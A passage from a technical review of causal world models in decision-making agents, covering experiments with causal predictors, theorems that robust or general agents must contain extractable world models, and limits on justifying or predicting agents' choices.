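Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions by an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. Their example is a delivery rover that learned in cities with mild weather and then moves somewhere with different friction or visibility. Their framework gives each variable its own mechanism and treats a changed condition as an intervention on one or more of these mechanisms. Before deployment, an engineer can replace the mechanism for friction, keep the rest, and calculate how well the rover's policy would do. If nobody knows what has changed, the rover can continually estimate both the change and its own location. They prove that this extra uncertainty preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods use.

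Their paper is pure theory, and it assumes that the engineer already has the causal model. They also warn that outcomes may not be enough to diagnose a change, because different changes can produce the same results. If a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four, something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning every tail into a head and half of the heads into tails.

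People sometimes also argue that an agent with the right causal graph will adapt to change faster because it has fewer parts to relearn. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues tested this in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2021), using the simplest case, in which one variable causes another. The model with the correct arrow had much less to relearn and usually adapted faster when they changed the cause, but the model with the reversed arrow was sometimes faster when they changed the effect. Transportability is therefore the better argument for causal models. A correct graph shows which results still hold after a stated change, regardless of how quickly an agent relearns the rest.

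### Does supplying the structure help?

These arguments show that causal structure can be necessary in principle. Three studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether giving an agent this structure improves its decisions in practice. All three mainly compare predictors with and without causal structure, so they provide only indirect evidence about model-free agents, which do not train a predictor.

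In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) built seven synthetic systems with known causal structure, five with 10 variables and two with 20. An agent predicted the effects of six actions over three steps and rejected any predicted to push a safety variable past its limit. If no action looked safe, it did nothing. Madapathi tested the agent with four predictors. One learned which variables affected which and had a separate mechanism for each variable, while the other three were ordinary neural networks. The score measured excess safety violations, where 0 matches a planner that knows the true system and 1 matches a planner that expects its actions to change nothing.

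On the 10-variable systems, the causal predictor scored 0.25 and the best of the others 0.31, a difference that could be noise. The advantage was clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which did not appear in any predictor's training: 0.18 compared with 0.28. On the 20-variable systems, the scores for single-variable actions were 0.41 and 0.53. One would expect this pattern if separate mechanisms are useful because an agent can recombine them. The causal predictor also had lower prediction errors than the other predictors in all 396 paired comparisons, and recovered the true graph in every run on the smaller systems.

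But the causal predictor had been given the right variables. When it had to learn its own from the observations, it scored 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger ones, worse than the ordinary predictors. Madapathi's explanation is that when the agent's action was supposed to set, say, the system's third variable, the program set the third internal variable, which need not correspond to it. Even against a causal predictor given the right variables, the ordinary predictors lost much of their disadvantage once Madapathi told them which variables an action sets and let them use that information directly. This is also causal knowledge, but an engineer can often supply it without drawing a graph.

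The same paper withdraws a claim from its first version, that causal structure had reduced safety violations 36-fold. Madapathi found that the original causal model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run. The rival network had failed because the unsafe actions in the test used larger values than any in its training data. With values inside the training range, the network's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. Madapathi deserves credit for such a thorough correction, which is also a reason for caution about large gains reported elsewhere. The new results are limited too, because the synthetic systems are exactly the kind the causal predictor assumes, with every variable observed apart from some noise.

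In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) tested their method, CausalCompose, on agents built on language models. The agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and dealt with customers of a simulated shop and airline. CausalCompose works out which parts of a system affect which others, predicts the consequences of a proposed action, and makes the agent revise actions whose prerequisites are missing. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed.

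| What the agent had | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| A predictor that follows past sequences of events | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| The true causal graph | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| CausalCompose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

CausalCompose performed best in every comparison. The row for the true graph is more informative because it separates the effect of correct causal structure from the rest of the method. On the household tasks, agents with the true graph did less than one percentage point better than agents with no predictor. On the airline tasks, they did worse than agents with the sequence predictor. In another test, making the current goal more prominent raised the success rate with the true graph from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. So an agent can have the right causal information and fail to use it, and some of CausalCompose's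 advantage may come from its checks on actions rather than its graph.

Most of these figures have no confidence intervals. Many of the retail and airline percentages are multiples of 1/21, which would fit runs of only 21 tasks. If so, the airline agents with the true graph completed five tasks and those with the sequence predictor completed seven. Song and Cai's cleanest result confirms the theory in a synthetic system built to match it, where they could vary the strength of a hidden common cause. As they increased that strength, the sequence predictor's error rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a predictor with the true structure stayed at about 0.040.

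*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) did the most to separate the value of a causal graph from the value of experiments. The researchers simulated teams of agents that had to open doors in order, steer around each other, or give way in a narrow corridor. Each agent's hidden intentions affect its actions, so a program that only watches experts may mistake their teamwork for how the environment works. The researchers therefore replaced a share of the experts' actions with random ones. They then trained several types of program to predict the next state, and gave all but one type an estimated causal graph.

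Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs made better predictions when the agents' behaviour changed. The share of random actions confounded this result, because a larger share improved both the graphs and the predictions. Among models trained with the same share, the accuracy of the graph made no separate difference. When the program could observe everything, a model without a graph did just as well.

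The graph did help when the agents saw only part of their surroundings and when the researchers changed the layout of the rooms. Agents given a deliberately corrupted graph did worse than agents given none. These results support the view that acting matters more than modelling, but the acting required a lot of data. According to Ghosh and colleagues' error bound, if half of all actions are random, each extra agent doubles the data needed for the same guarantee. They advise against using uniform random actions outside a simulation without a separate safety system.

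### Where the graph comes from

The argument so far assumes that someone can draw the correct causal graph. Ge and colleagues observe that most existing studies start from sophisticated prior knowledge or a strong causal model, which hospitals and businesses usually lack. Five variables allow 29,281 causal graphs, and ten allow more than a billion billion. A graph may imply that some variables are independent once others are fixed, so algorithms can rule out graphs whose implied independences the data contradict. But different graphs can imply the same independences, and recorded data alone cannot distinguish them. The clinic's three-variable graph, in which severity affects treatment and both affect recovery, implies no independences, so this method cannot rule it out.

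Experts can fill the gap, but they have to make many assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. An arrow means only that one variable may affect another directly, so leaving it out assumes that there is no direct effect. An intensive care unit that records a hundred variables has 4,950 pairs of them, and every pair without an arrow is an assumption that could be false. Even one wrong arrow can lead to the wrong decision, as in the example of the nurse's severity column, where turning a single arrow around reversed the best decision.

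Defenders of explicit models reply that methods without a causal graph still depend on causal assumptions. A program that estimates the effect of treatment directly from the clinic's records relies on the assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery. That assumption is also a claim about a missing arrow, and in the clinic it is false. If it were drawn in a graph, any doctor on the ward could point out the error. The graph doesn't have to be complete. To correct the clinic's records, an analyst needs to know what the doctors considered when they chose whom to treat, but can leave out most of human biology. If experts disagree about an arrow, the analyst can repeat the calculation with and without it to see whether the decision changes.

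This reply seems right about agents that learn from records of other people's decisions. They depend on causal assumptions whether or not anyone states them, and stated assumptions are easier to correct. Sometimes the disputed assumption is harmless. Ge and colleagues mention a small investor whose trades don't move the market, so the investor can work out from past prices what other trades would have earned. The reply is much weaker for an online learner that controls its own actions, explores, and stays in the environment where it was trained, because that learner never needed the assumption.

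The reply shows that anyone who wants to rely on a hospital's records needs the right graph for that hospital, but it doesn't show that anyone has one. Experts who cannot agree on a graph are left with ranges such as 0.27 to 0.77. To narrow those ranges, they will probably have to run a trial, as the online learner did from the start.

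## The case that capable agents already contain a causal model

When experts cannot agree on a causal graph, an agent that already makes good decisions might supply one. Since 2024, several theorems have shown that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of conditions or goals must contain a model of its environment, even if nobody tried to give it one. If real agents satisfy the theorems' premises, it matters much less whether engineers build in a causal model, because good agents would already have one that people could extract and check.

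The theorems also fill a gap in the argument for explicit models. Transportability theory covers what an agent can carry over to a new setting if it has only causal assumptions to rely on. Richens and Everitt object that a neural network can exploit other regularities, which may often be enough for good decisions. They therefore prove their theorem without assuming anything about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

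### The good regulator theorem

The idea is older than modern reinforcement learning. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but their proof supports much less than the title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that the theorem concerns a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, and the theorem's "model" is just this rule from states to actions. The rule may prescribe the same action for every state, so a heater stuck on medium counts as a model of a room that always needs medium heat.

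A recent version improves on this, but the model it attributes to an agent depends partly on an observer's interpretation. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an agent regulates an environment well exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them in a roughly Bayesian way. The observer need not adopt this interpretation. The environment also need not be the one the agent is in, because the observer may be asking how the agent would do somewhere else.

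Neither theorem shows that the agent has learned anything. To show that, one has to infer from the agent's choices facts about the environment that someone could have got wrong.

### What adapting to change reveals

Richens and Everitt argue that agents that keep performing well when their environment changes must contain a causal model. The online post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. If an agent can keep its reward high despite all sorts of disturbances, it must have learned how the direct causes of the reward affect it, then what affects those causes, and so on back through every variable that matters.

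A small example shows how an investigator could recover this information. Suppose a hospital program guesses each evening whether a patient will have a fever overnight, and earns one point for a correct guess. The investigator wants to know whether infection causes fever. The program does not output probabilities, but the investigator can describe changed conditions to it and see what it guesses. Assume it always makes the best guess for those conditions.

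The investigator first describes a ward where nobody has an infection, and the program guesses "no fever". This shows only that fever is the less likely outcome there. So the investigator describes mixtures. In a share q of cases the patient has no infection, and in the remaining cases a drug reaction is certain to cause a fever. When q is close to 1 the program guesses "no fever", and when q is close to 0 it guesses "fever". Suppose it switches at q = 5/7. The two guesses must be equally good at that point. If p is the chance that an uninfected patient has no fever, then

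pq = (1 − p)q + (1 − q), and therefore p = 1/(2q)

With q = 5/7, p is 0.7, so an uninfected patient has a 0.3 chance of a fever.

Next the investigator describes a ward where everyone has an infection. The program guesses "fever", and the investigator mixes in cases where a drug is certain to prevent it. This time the switch comes at q = 5/9, which gives a 0.9 chance of fever. Setting infection from outside raised the chance of fever from 0.3 to 0.9, so infection must be a cause of fever. If fever caused infection instead, setting infection would have left the chance of fever at 0.3. The probabilities come from an example with two unnamed variables in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

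Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. They consider an agent that has the best policy under every mixture of "local" interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule regardless of the other variables, for example by setting it to a value or adding a constant to it. From that agent's choices, an investigator can reconstruct the graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the reward. This includes variables the agent never observes, as would be the case if the program in the example had no access to infection tests.

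The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Someone tells the agent what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to unannounced changes is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. A guess about a fever meets this condition, but a decision to treat the patient does not.
- No single policy is best under all conditions. Otherwise the agent could ignore the changes and would have nothing to learn about them.
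- The environment's probabilities are not finely tuned to hide a cause. For example, a variable might change how widely profits vary without changing their average, and an agent that maximises average profit could then ignore it. The theorem holds for "almost all" parameter values because such cases have measure zero.
- The investigator knows the reward function, and the set of variables includes all common causes.

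Real agents are never perfect, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents with some regret. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. Suppose the fever program can make any guess whose chance of being right is within 0.05 of the best. It might switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the investigator would estimate p to be between 0.67 and 0.74 when the true value is 0.70. Doubling the tolerance to 0.10 roughly doubles the error. This error can hide weak causes. If infection changed the chance of fever by only two percentage points, the investigator could not find the arrow from this program's guesses.

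They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret under such changes. So for decisions of this kind, the information needed to adapt well is equivalent to the information in a good causal model.

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment rules out most of reinforcement learning, where agents act to change their environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove without this assumption that robust agents learn a causal model. They extend the result to sequences of decisions under partial observation and to environments with several agents. In the multi-agent case, they identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the others.

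Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents*, illustrates the extraction procedure with a program that controls a garden sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The program earns reward for wet grass and loses some for using water. At that stage, the investigator had to know the immediate effects of the agent's action before using the algorithm, in this case how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. The algorithm could then recover how the month affects the rain. In the clinic, the investigator would already have to know the effect of treatment, which is what the investigation is meant to find out.

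### What pursuing long goals reveals

The 2024 theorem concerns an agent with one goal under many conditions, whereas Richens and colleagues consider an agent with many goals in one unchanging environment. They present their result as an answer to Brooks's argument against internal models.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal can require several steps in order, and it can let the agent choose between alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the robot is good at its job, its choice carries information about how likely the repair is to work.

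They call the number of steps the depth of the goal, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. With δ = 0.1, its chance of achieving any goal is at least 90% of the best achievable chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the estimate that an investigator extracts from the agent's choices. They prove that

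|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent that achieves its goals as often as possible, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 10 and 0.065 at depth 100. If the agent achieves depth-100 goals only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.092. So an agent may have to contain accurate information about its environment even if it is fairly unreliable at long tasks.

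The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.001, even a perfect agent at depth 100 could yield an estimate that is wrong by 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents need to learn only the more common transitions. This gap matters for consequential decisions, because a doctor would want the model to include a drug reaction that kills one patient in a thousand.

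Their second theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate results. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal that its next action decides, we can't infer any bounds on the transition probabilities from its choices. In the clinic, an agent that always picks the treatment with the better chance of recovery reveals which treatment is better, but not whether the recovery rates are 0.70 and 0.55 or 0.02 and 0.01. If it learned by Q-learning, its stored values would contain estimates of those rates, but it could choose well without them. Many medical and business decisions have this one-step form, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model behind them. It also allows for the simplest of Brooks's robots, which react to what is in front of them without a world model.

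### Working out a probability from bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a version of the extraction procedure that is easy to follow by hand. Suppose a robot can press a reset button on a stalled machine, and each press restarts the machine with probability 0.3, a figure the investigator doesn't know. The robot's goal is to press the button on ten occasions when the machine has stalled and to win a bet on the number of restarts. Its first action commits it to either "at most k" or "more than k", and an optimal agent chooses whichever is more likely.

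| k | Chance of at most k restarts in 10 | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | At most 5 |

The agent switches sides at k = 3. Nayebi's formula turns its bets into an estimate:

P̂ = (1/n) [ Σ (1 − q_k) − 1/2 ], summed over k = 0, 1, …, n

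Here n is the number of attempts and q_k is the probability that the agent bets on "at most k". For the optimal agent, 1 − q_k is 1 when k is 0, 1 or 2, and 0 after that. The sum is 3, so the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at k = 30 and the estimate is (30 − 0.5)/100 = 0.295. Longer goals allow a more precise estimate because they give a finer scale. The investigator needs only the agent's opening action for each bet and can skip the button presses.

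The agent's mistakes make the estimate less accurate. An agent with a failure rate of 40% could bet on "at most 2", because that bet wins 38% of the time when the best bet wins 62%. The estimate would then fall to 0.15. The same agent could not bet on "at most 1", which wins far too rarely. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet produces an estimate of 0.5 for every transition in every environment. The estimate is therefore informative only if the agent is good at the bets.

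Richens and colleagues tested a similar procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, using longer records to produce more competent agents. For each agent, they measured the average error in the extracted probabilities and found n, the greatest goal depth at which its average failure rate was no more than 4%. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does, so it was about half as large when n was four times as large.

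All of these agents failed some goals completely, however much data they had. The theorem requires the failure rate to hold for every goal, so its bound did not apply to them. The extraction still worked because they did well on average, which is encouraging, since any real agent will fail at something. But a hospital has far more than 20 states, and the training data came from random actions. As in the clinic's randomised trial, nothing hidden had influenced those actions, so the agents could learn the correct probabilities from the data. The experiment does not show what one would extract from an agent trained on doctors' confounded records.

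### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Several papers from 2026 weaken the premises further. Nayebi proves that average performance on the bets is enough, as the experiment suggested, and allows the agent to choose at random some of the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The proof needs a limit because the coin-tossing agent wins half its bets, so its failure rate is never above one half, yet nothing can be learned from its bets.

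Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, in which the agent chooses between a run of one outcome and a run of the other. Suppose the true chance that a restart succeeds is 0.3. An optimal agent would rather try for three failed restarts in a row than for one success, which implies that the chance is below 0.318. It would also rather try for one success than for four failures in a row, which implies that the chance is above 0.275. In general, the error shrinks faster with goal length than in the original theorem, and the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

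The same paper extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in. The investigator can recover the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent, a result that Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. This works because the goals refer to the real states. An agent can achieve them by placing the right bet and then acting at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may succeed without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without any knowledge of the hidden environment. The result might also fail under a time limit, because acting at random is slow.

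Nayebi asks what an agent must contain when it can see only part of its surroundings and the bets concern what it will observe. The choice between betting for and against a fever then shows only whether the chance of a fever, given the agent's information, is above or below one half. To narrow the range, the investigator can have the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. If the agent prefers betting on a fever to a lottery with a 65% chance of winning, but not to one with a 75% chance, the probability it is acting on lies between 65% and 75%.

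Agents in this position also need memory. Suppose two patients have the same readings this evening, but their histories make a fever likely for one and unlikely for the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way on both patients, and will be wrong about one of them. Low regret therefore implies that the agent's memory distinguishes such histories, as long as the tests include cases where the difference matters, but the memory may lack distinctions that no test depends on.

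Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion without Richens and Everitt's assumption that the agent is told about a change in conditions. Their agents have to work out for themselves which conditions they are in. They prove that if two sets of conditions require different actions in the same state, an agent that does well in both must have something in its memory that tells them apart. An investigator can recover the local transition probabilities from that memory only if it also holds enough to predict the values of a range of further goals, each of which tests one step of the environment's behaviour.

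They tested the idea in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a junction, where the agent must go up or down to reach its goal. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Most of the agents weren't told which version they were in. After training, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each agent's next position from the agent's internal activity at the junction. The table compares this network's error rate with that of always guessing the agent's most common next position.

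| Agent | Goals reached | Prediction error from internal activity | Error of the fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions and its own actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but told the version | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent network, told the version | 78% | 0% | 52% |

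An agent that picked a direction and stuck with it would have reached half the goals. The agent without memory did worse, and often failed to commit to a direction at the junction. The agents with memory learned to try one direction and see where it took them. When they first reached the junction, their internal activity did not show which version of the maze they were in. When they came back after a wrong turn, a simple classifier could identify the version from that activity with 97% to 100% accuracy.

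These results fit the theorem about memory better than they fit the idea that better agents contain better models. Among the agents that had to work out the version themselves, the most successful agent's internal activity was less useful for prediction than that of either recurrent network. With only eight training runs per agent, this ordering could be chance. But the last row of the table shows a recurrent network that still missed about a fifth of its goals, even though its internal activity predicted the next position perfectly.

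### Containing a model and using it

That network illustrates a limit of all these theorems. They show that an agent contains facts about its environment in the sense that an investigator can work them out from its choices. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show what the agent uses the information for, or whether it plans with it. A list of the best bet for every k would contain the machine's restart probability in the same sense, although nothing in the list predicts anything. To learn more, investigators have to look inside the agent, as Bush and colleagues did when they found planning in their Sokoban player.

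Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents because, by their theorem, any general agent must contain the information in a world model. The theorem still allows model-free training to produce such an agent. Training one is therefore at least as hard as learning how its environment works, whichever method is used.

### How many real agents qualify

The theorems apply to agents that do well across a very wide range of tests, and few such agents may exist. Richens and Everitt's result requires an agent to do well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. They expect that an agent that handles fewer interventions would still contain part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

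*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the premise of the 2025 theorem is also hard to meet. Richens and colleagues point out that for any failure rate below 100%, one can extract an arbitrarily accurate model by making the goals long enough. But Lu and colleagues prove that if a deterministic agent chooses its actions from the current state alone and falls short of the best policy, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal on which it does worse. For example, where shortfalls multiply, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on a single step would achieve about 37% of the best possible rate on a hundred such steps in a row.

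Lu and colleagues therefore give up on guarantees for the whole environment and certify one transition at a time. They argue that this suits real tasks, which often depend on a few critical steps. An agent that shops online has to log in and submit the order form correctly, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never needs. If its failure rate on goals about one transition is δ, below one half, the error for that transition is at most

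[1/(2(n + 1))] × [1/(1 − 2δ)] + [δ/(1 − 2δ)] × P(1 − P)

For P = 0.3, a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 100, this is about 0.032. Most of it comes from the second term, which longer goals do not reduce. As written, Lu and colleagues' algorithm also takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it can't confirm that an agent is right about a step unless people already understand that step.

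Extraction would also take a lot of work. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so placing about 100 bets on each takes about 200,000 questions. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient give more than a billion states. The agent must also accept new goals or descriptions of changed conditions as inputs. A program trained only to maximise recoveries accepts neither, and Letcher and colleagues' result suggests that its values may fit several different environments. Even a successful extraction from a long-goal agent produces an enormous table of probabilities, which is much harder for a doctor to dispute than a graph with a few arrows. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

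### New goals and changed conditions

The 2024 and 2025 theorems imply different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent that achieves any goal in a fixed environment needs to know what state its actions will lead to, but not how the parts of that state affect each other. Richens and colleagues show that almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between two parts of the state.

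Suppose an agent on the fever ward can predict, for every action open to it, how likely a patient is to have an infection, a fever, both or neither tomorrow. It can plan for any goal about infections and fevers. But its predictions would be the same whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection. If the hospital starts giving everyone a new drug that suppresses fever, the agent needs to know which causes which. If infection causes fever, the drug will leave as many patients infected as before, and a normal temperature will become a poor sign that a patient is well.

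An agent can be excellent at new tasks in the environment where it was trained and still lack the causal knowledge to cope when that environment changes. Evidence that a system handles many instructions is therefore weaker support for relying on it under a distribution shift than it might seem. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities do not in general determine the answers to counterfactual questions, which further limits what one can extract from an agent.

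### Where the model would have to come from

The theorems show that a sufficiently robust agent contains a causal model, but not that training on reward will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt accept this and draw a conclusion that favours Pearl's side of the argument. If the data an agent learns from do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn to adapt to every change, whatever its architecture. The two clinics with identical records are an example, since no agent trained only on those records could do well in both.

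This also makes it hard to use the theorems as a reason to trust an agent. To apply them, someone has to show that the agent does well under a wide range of changes, which is most of what people wanted to know. Good results under the tested changes do not imply that the agent contains what it would need to handle untested ones.

The extraction procedures can still help find mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, their procedure returns that model. If the program that learned in a simulator built from the clinic's confounded records accepted bets as goals, it would switch sides at 54 recoveries for 100 treated patients and at 75 for 100 untreated patients, which gives estimates of 0.535 and 0.745. An auditor who compared these figures with a trial, where the rates are 0.70 and 0.55, would find the mistake before the program treated anybody.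 Without the trial, the bets would look reasonable, because a program that had correctly learned the second clinic, where the treatment does harm, would place the same bets.

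## The case that these agents cannot justify their choices

An auditor who extracts the correct recovery rates from an agent learns what happens to patients in general. But if a patient dies after the agent's treatment, the family will want to know whether that patient would have lived without it. Critics argue that an agent with no account of causes cannot answer such questions, and so should not be given decisions that somebody will have to justify. The strength of this argument depends on what "justify" means, because the word covers several tasks that require different kinds of causal knowledge.

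### Explaining, justifying and answering for a choice

Suppose an agent at the clinic withholds treatment from a patient, who then dies. People might ask the following questions about its choice.

| Task | Question | Level of causal question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how the program produced the choice | Would it have treated the patient if the recorded temperature had been higher? | Intervention or counterfactual, but about the program | Running the program again with a different input |
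| Justifying the choice by its expected effects | Did treatment offer patients like this one a better chance? | Intervention | A trial, the agent's own experiments, or suitable records and a causal model |
| Answering for the choice afterwards | Would this patient have lived with treatment? | Counterfactual, with a known outcome | A causal model of how individual patients respond; experience usually gives only a range |

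Engineers can explain a choice in this narrow sense without knowing any medicine, because they can rerun the program, though they can't repeat the patient's treatment from the same starting point. If they saved the inputs, the version of the policy and any random numbers it used, they can reproduce the decision exactly, then change one input and see whether the choice changes. Turning many such reruns into reasons a doctor could use is harder.

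A true explanation of a choice may still be a poor justification for it. A program that learned from the clinic's confounded records withholds treatment because treated patients recovered less often in those records. This accurately explains the choice, but the choice is wrong because treatment helps.

In *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call a causal approach "generally mandatory" when decisions directly affect safety, health or legal outcomes. They consider a system built without one a heuristic, which may be acceptable for recommending music. But, like Schulte and Poupart, they accept that online reinforcement learning often identifies the effects of its actions anyway. The recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.55 from an agent that randomised treatment at the clinic are the kind of evidence doctors use to justify a prescription.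 So the critics' case against online learners depends mostly on what happens after a decision goes wrong.

### Why hindsight questions outrun experience

Suppose two populations have the same illness. In one, half the patients recover and half die, whether or not they are treated. In the other, half the patients recover only with treatment and the rest recover only without it, so treating everyone saves half of them and kills the other half. In a trial of either population, 50% of patients would recover with treatment and 50% without. Even a larger trial would not distinguish the two populations, because each patient gets only one of the two options.

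Suppose a patient dies after treatment. Schulte and Poupart describe the standard way to work out what would have happened otherwise. We use the outcome to update our beliefs about the hidden causes, then change the action and predict the result. In the population where treatment affects nobody, the death shows that this patient would have died without treatment too. In the population where treatment saves some and kills others, it shows that treatment killed this patient, who would have lived without it. Both populations produce the same trial results, so those results can't determine which answer is correct.

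Nayebi's proof that transition probabilities do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions uses the same construction. In one of Nayebi's models, a fair coin decides the outcome regardless of the action. In the other, switching actions reverses the outcome the coin would have given. Both actions succeed half the time in both models. An agent could therefore place every one of Nayebi's bets perfectly without containing any information about which model is true, which limits how a court could use the theorems about implicit causal models.

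The problem disappears when every action has exactly one possible result. In Sokoban, a player can go back to the move that trapped a box and see what another move would have done. A simulator that uses random numbers can make the same comparison by reusing them, but the result depends on how the programmer made those numbers affect each outcome.

Schulte and Poupart divide Pearl's highest level into what-if questions, which ignore the outcome, and hindsight questions, which take it into account. In their example, a healthy hockey player near the goal decides not to shoot. An online learner can tell from experience that a shot would have had a 1/2 chance of going in. But suppose the team scores a moment later. Only an unfit goalkeeper lets in a goal in this example, so we now know that the goalkeeper was unfit and that a shot would certainly have gone in. To reach that conclusion, we need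 the rule about goalkeepers as well as the success rate of past shots.

Experience can still narrow the answer to a hindsight question, sometimes enough to settle a dispute. Suppose every patient at the clinic who doesn't recover dies. Without treatment, 45 in every hundred die, and the trial results are consistent with the treatment saving anywhere from 15 to 45 in every hundred. So if the agent left a patient untreated and the patient died, the chance that treatment would have saved that patient is between one-third and one. If the patient died after treatment, the trial results give no information about whether the treatment was to blame, because the chance that the patient would have lived without it could be anything from zero to one.

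The answer is clearer when the treatment is more effective. If 90% of patients recovered with treatment and 20% without it, 80 of every 100 untreated patients would die, and at least 70 of those 80 would have lived if treated. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities could then find that withholding treatment caused a death, even if nobody had a causal model of the illness.

A missing input can also make a hindsight question look harder than it is. If a blood test could identify the patients the treatment would kill, a trial that recorded the results would distinguish the two populations. An online learner given those results would learn to treat only the patients who benefit, and everyone in the second population would recover.

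### What behaviour reveals about the next decision

People who have to answer for an agent also need to know what it will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how much an observer can predict from the agent's past decisions and their results. They make the generous assumption that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model and always picks the action that this model rates best. They also assume that the model is right about what each action does in the training environment, and that the observer has data on all of those effects.

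Their example is an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also influences. In training, 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B. The hospital then wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of patients had before. Two different models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they predict different outcomes for the patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. The table shows how many out of 100 patients recover.

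| Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 in training | 40 | 60 |
| The 40 whose blood pressure was already at that level | 20 | 40 |
| The other 60 on the second drug, in the first model | 0 | 40 |
| The other 60 on the second drug, in the second model | 60 | 0 |

Summed over the groups, the first model's scores are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so an agent using it would choose B. The second model's scores are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so an agent using it would choose A. The observer cannot tell which model the agent's behaviour reflects, and more training data will not help, because the drug did not change anyone's blood pressure during training.

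The observer can predict more when the new condition was already common. In the example, B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If 90% of patients had already been at the new blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, then B would cure at least 90% of patients on the second drug and A at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose A. By the same arithmetic, the observer can rule out A whenever more than two-thirds of patients were already at that level.

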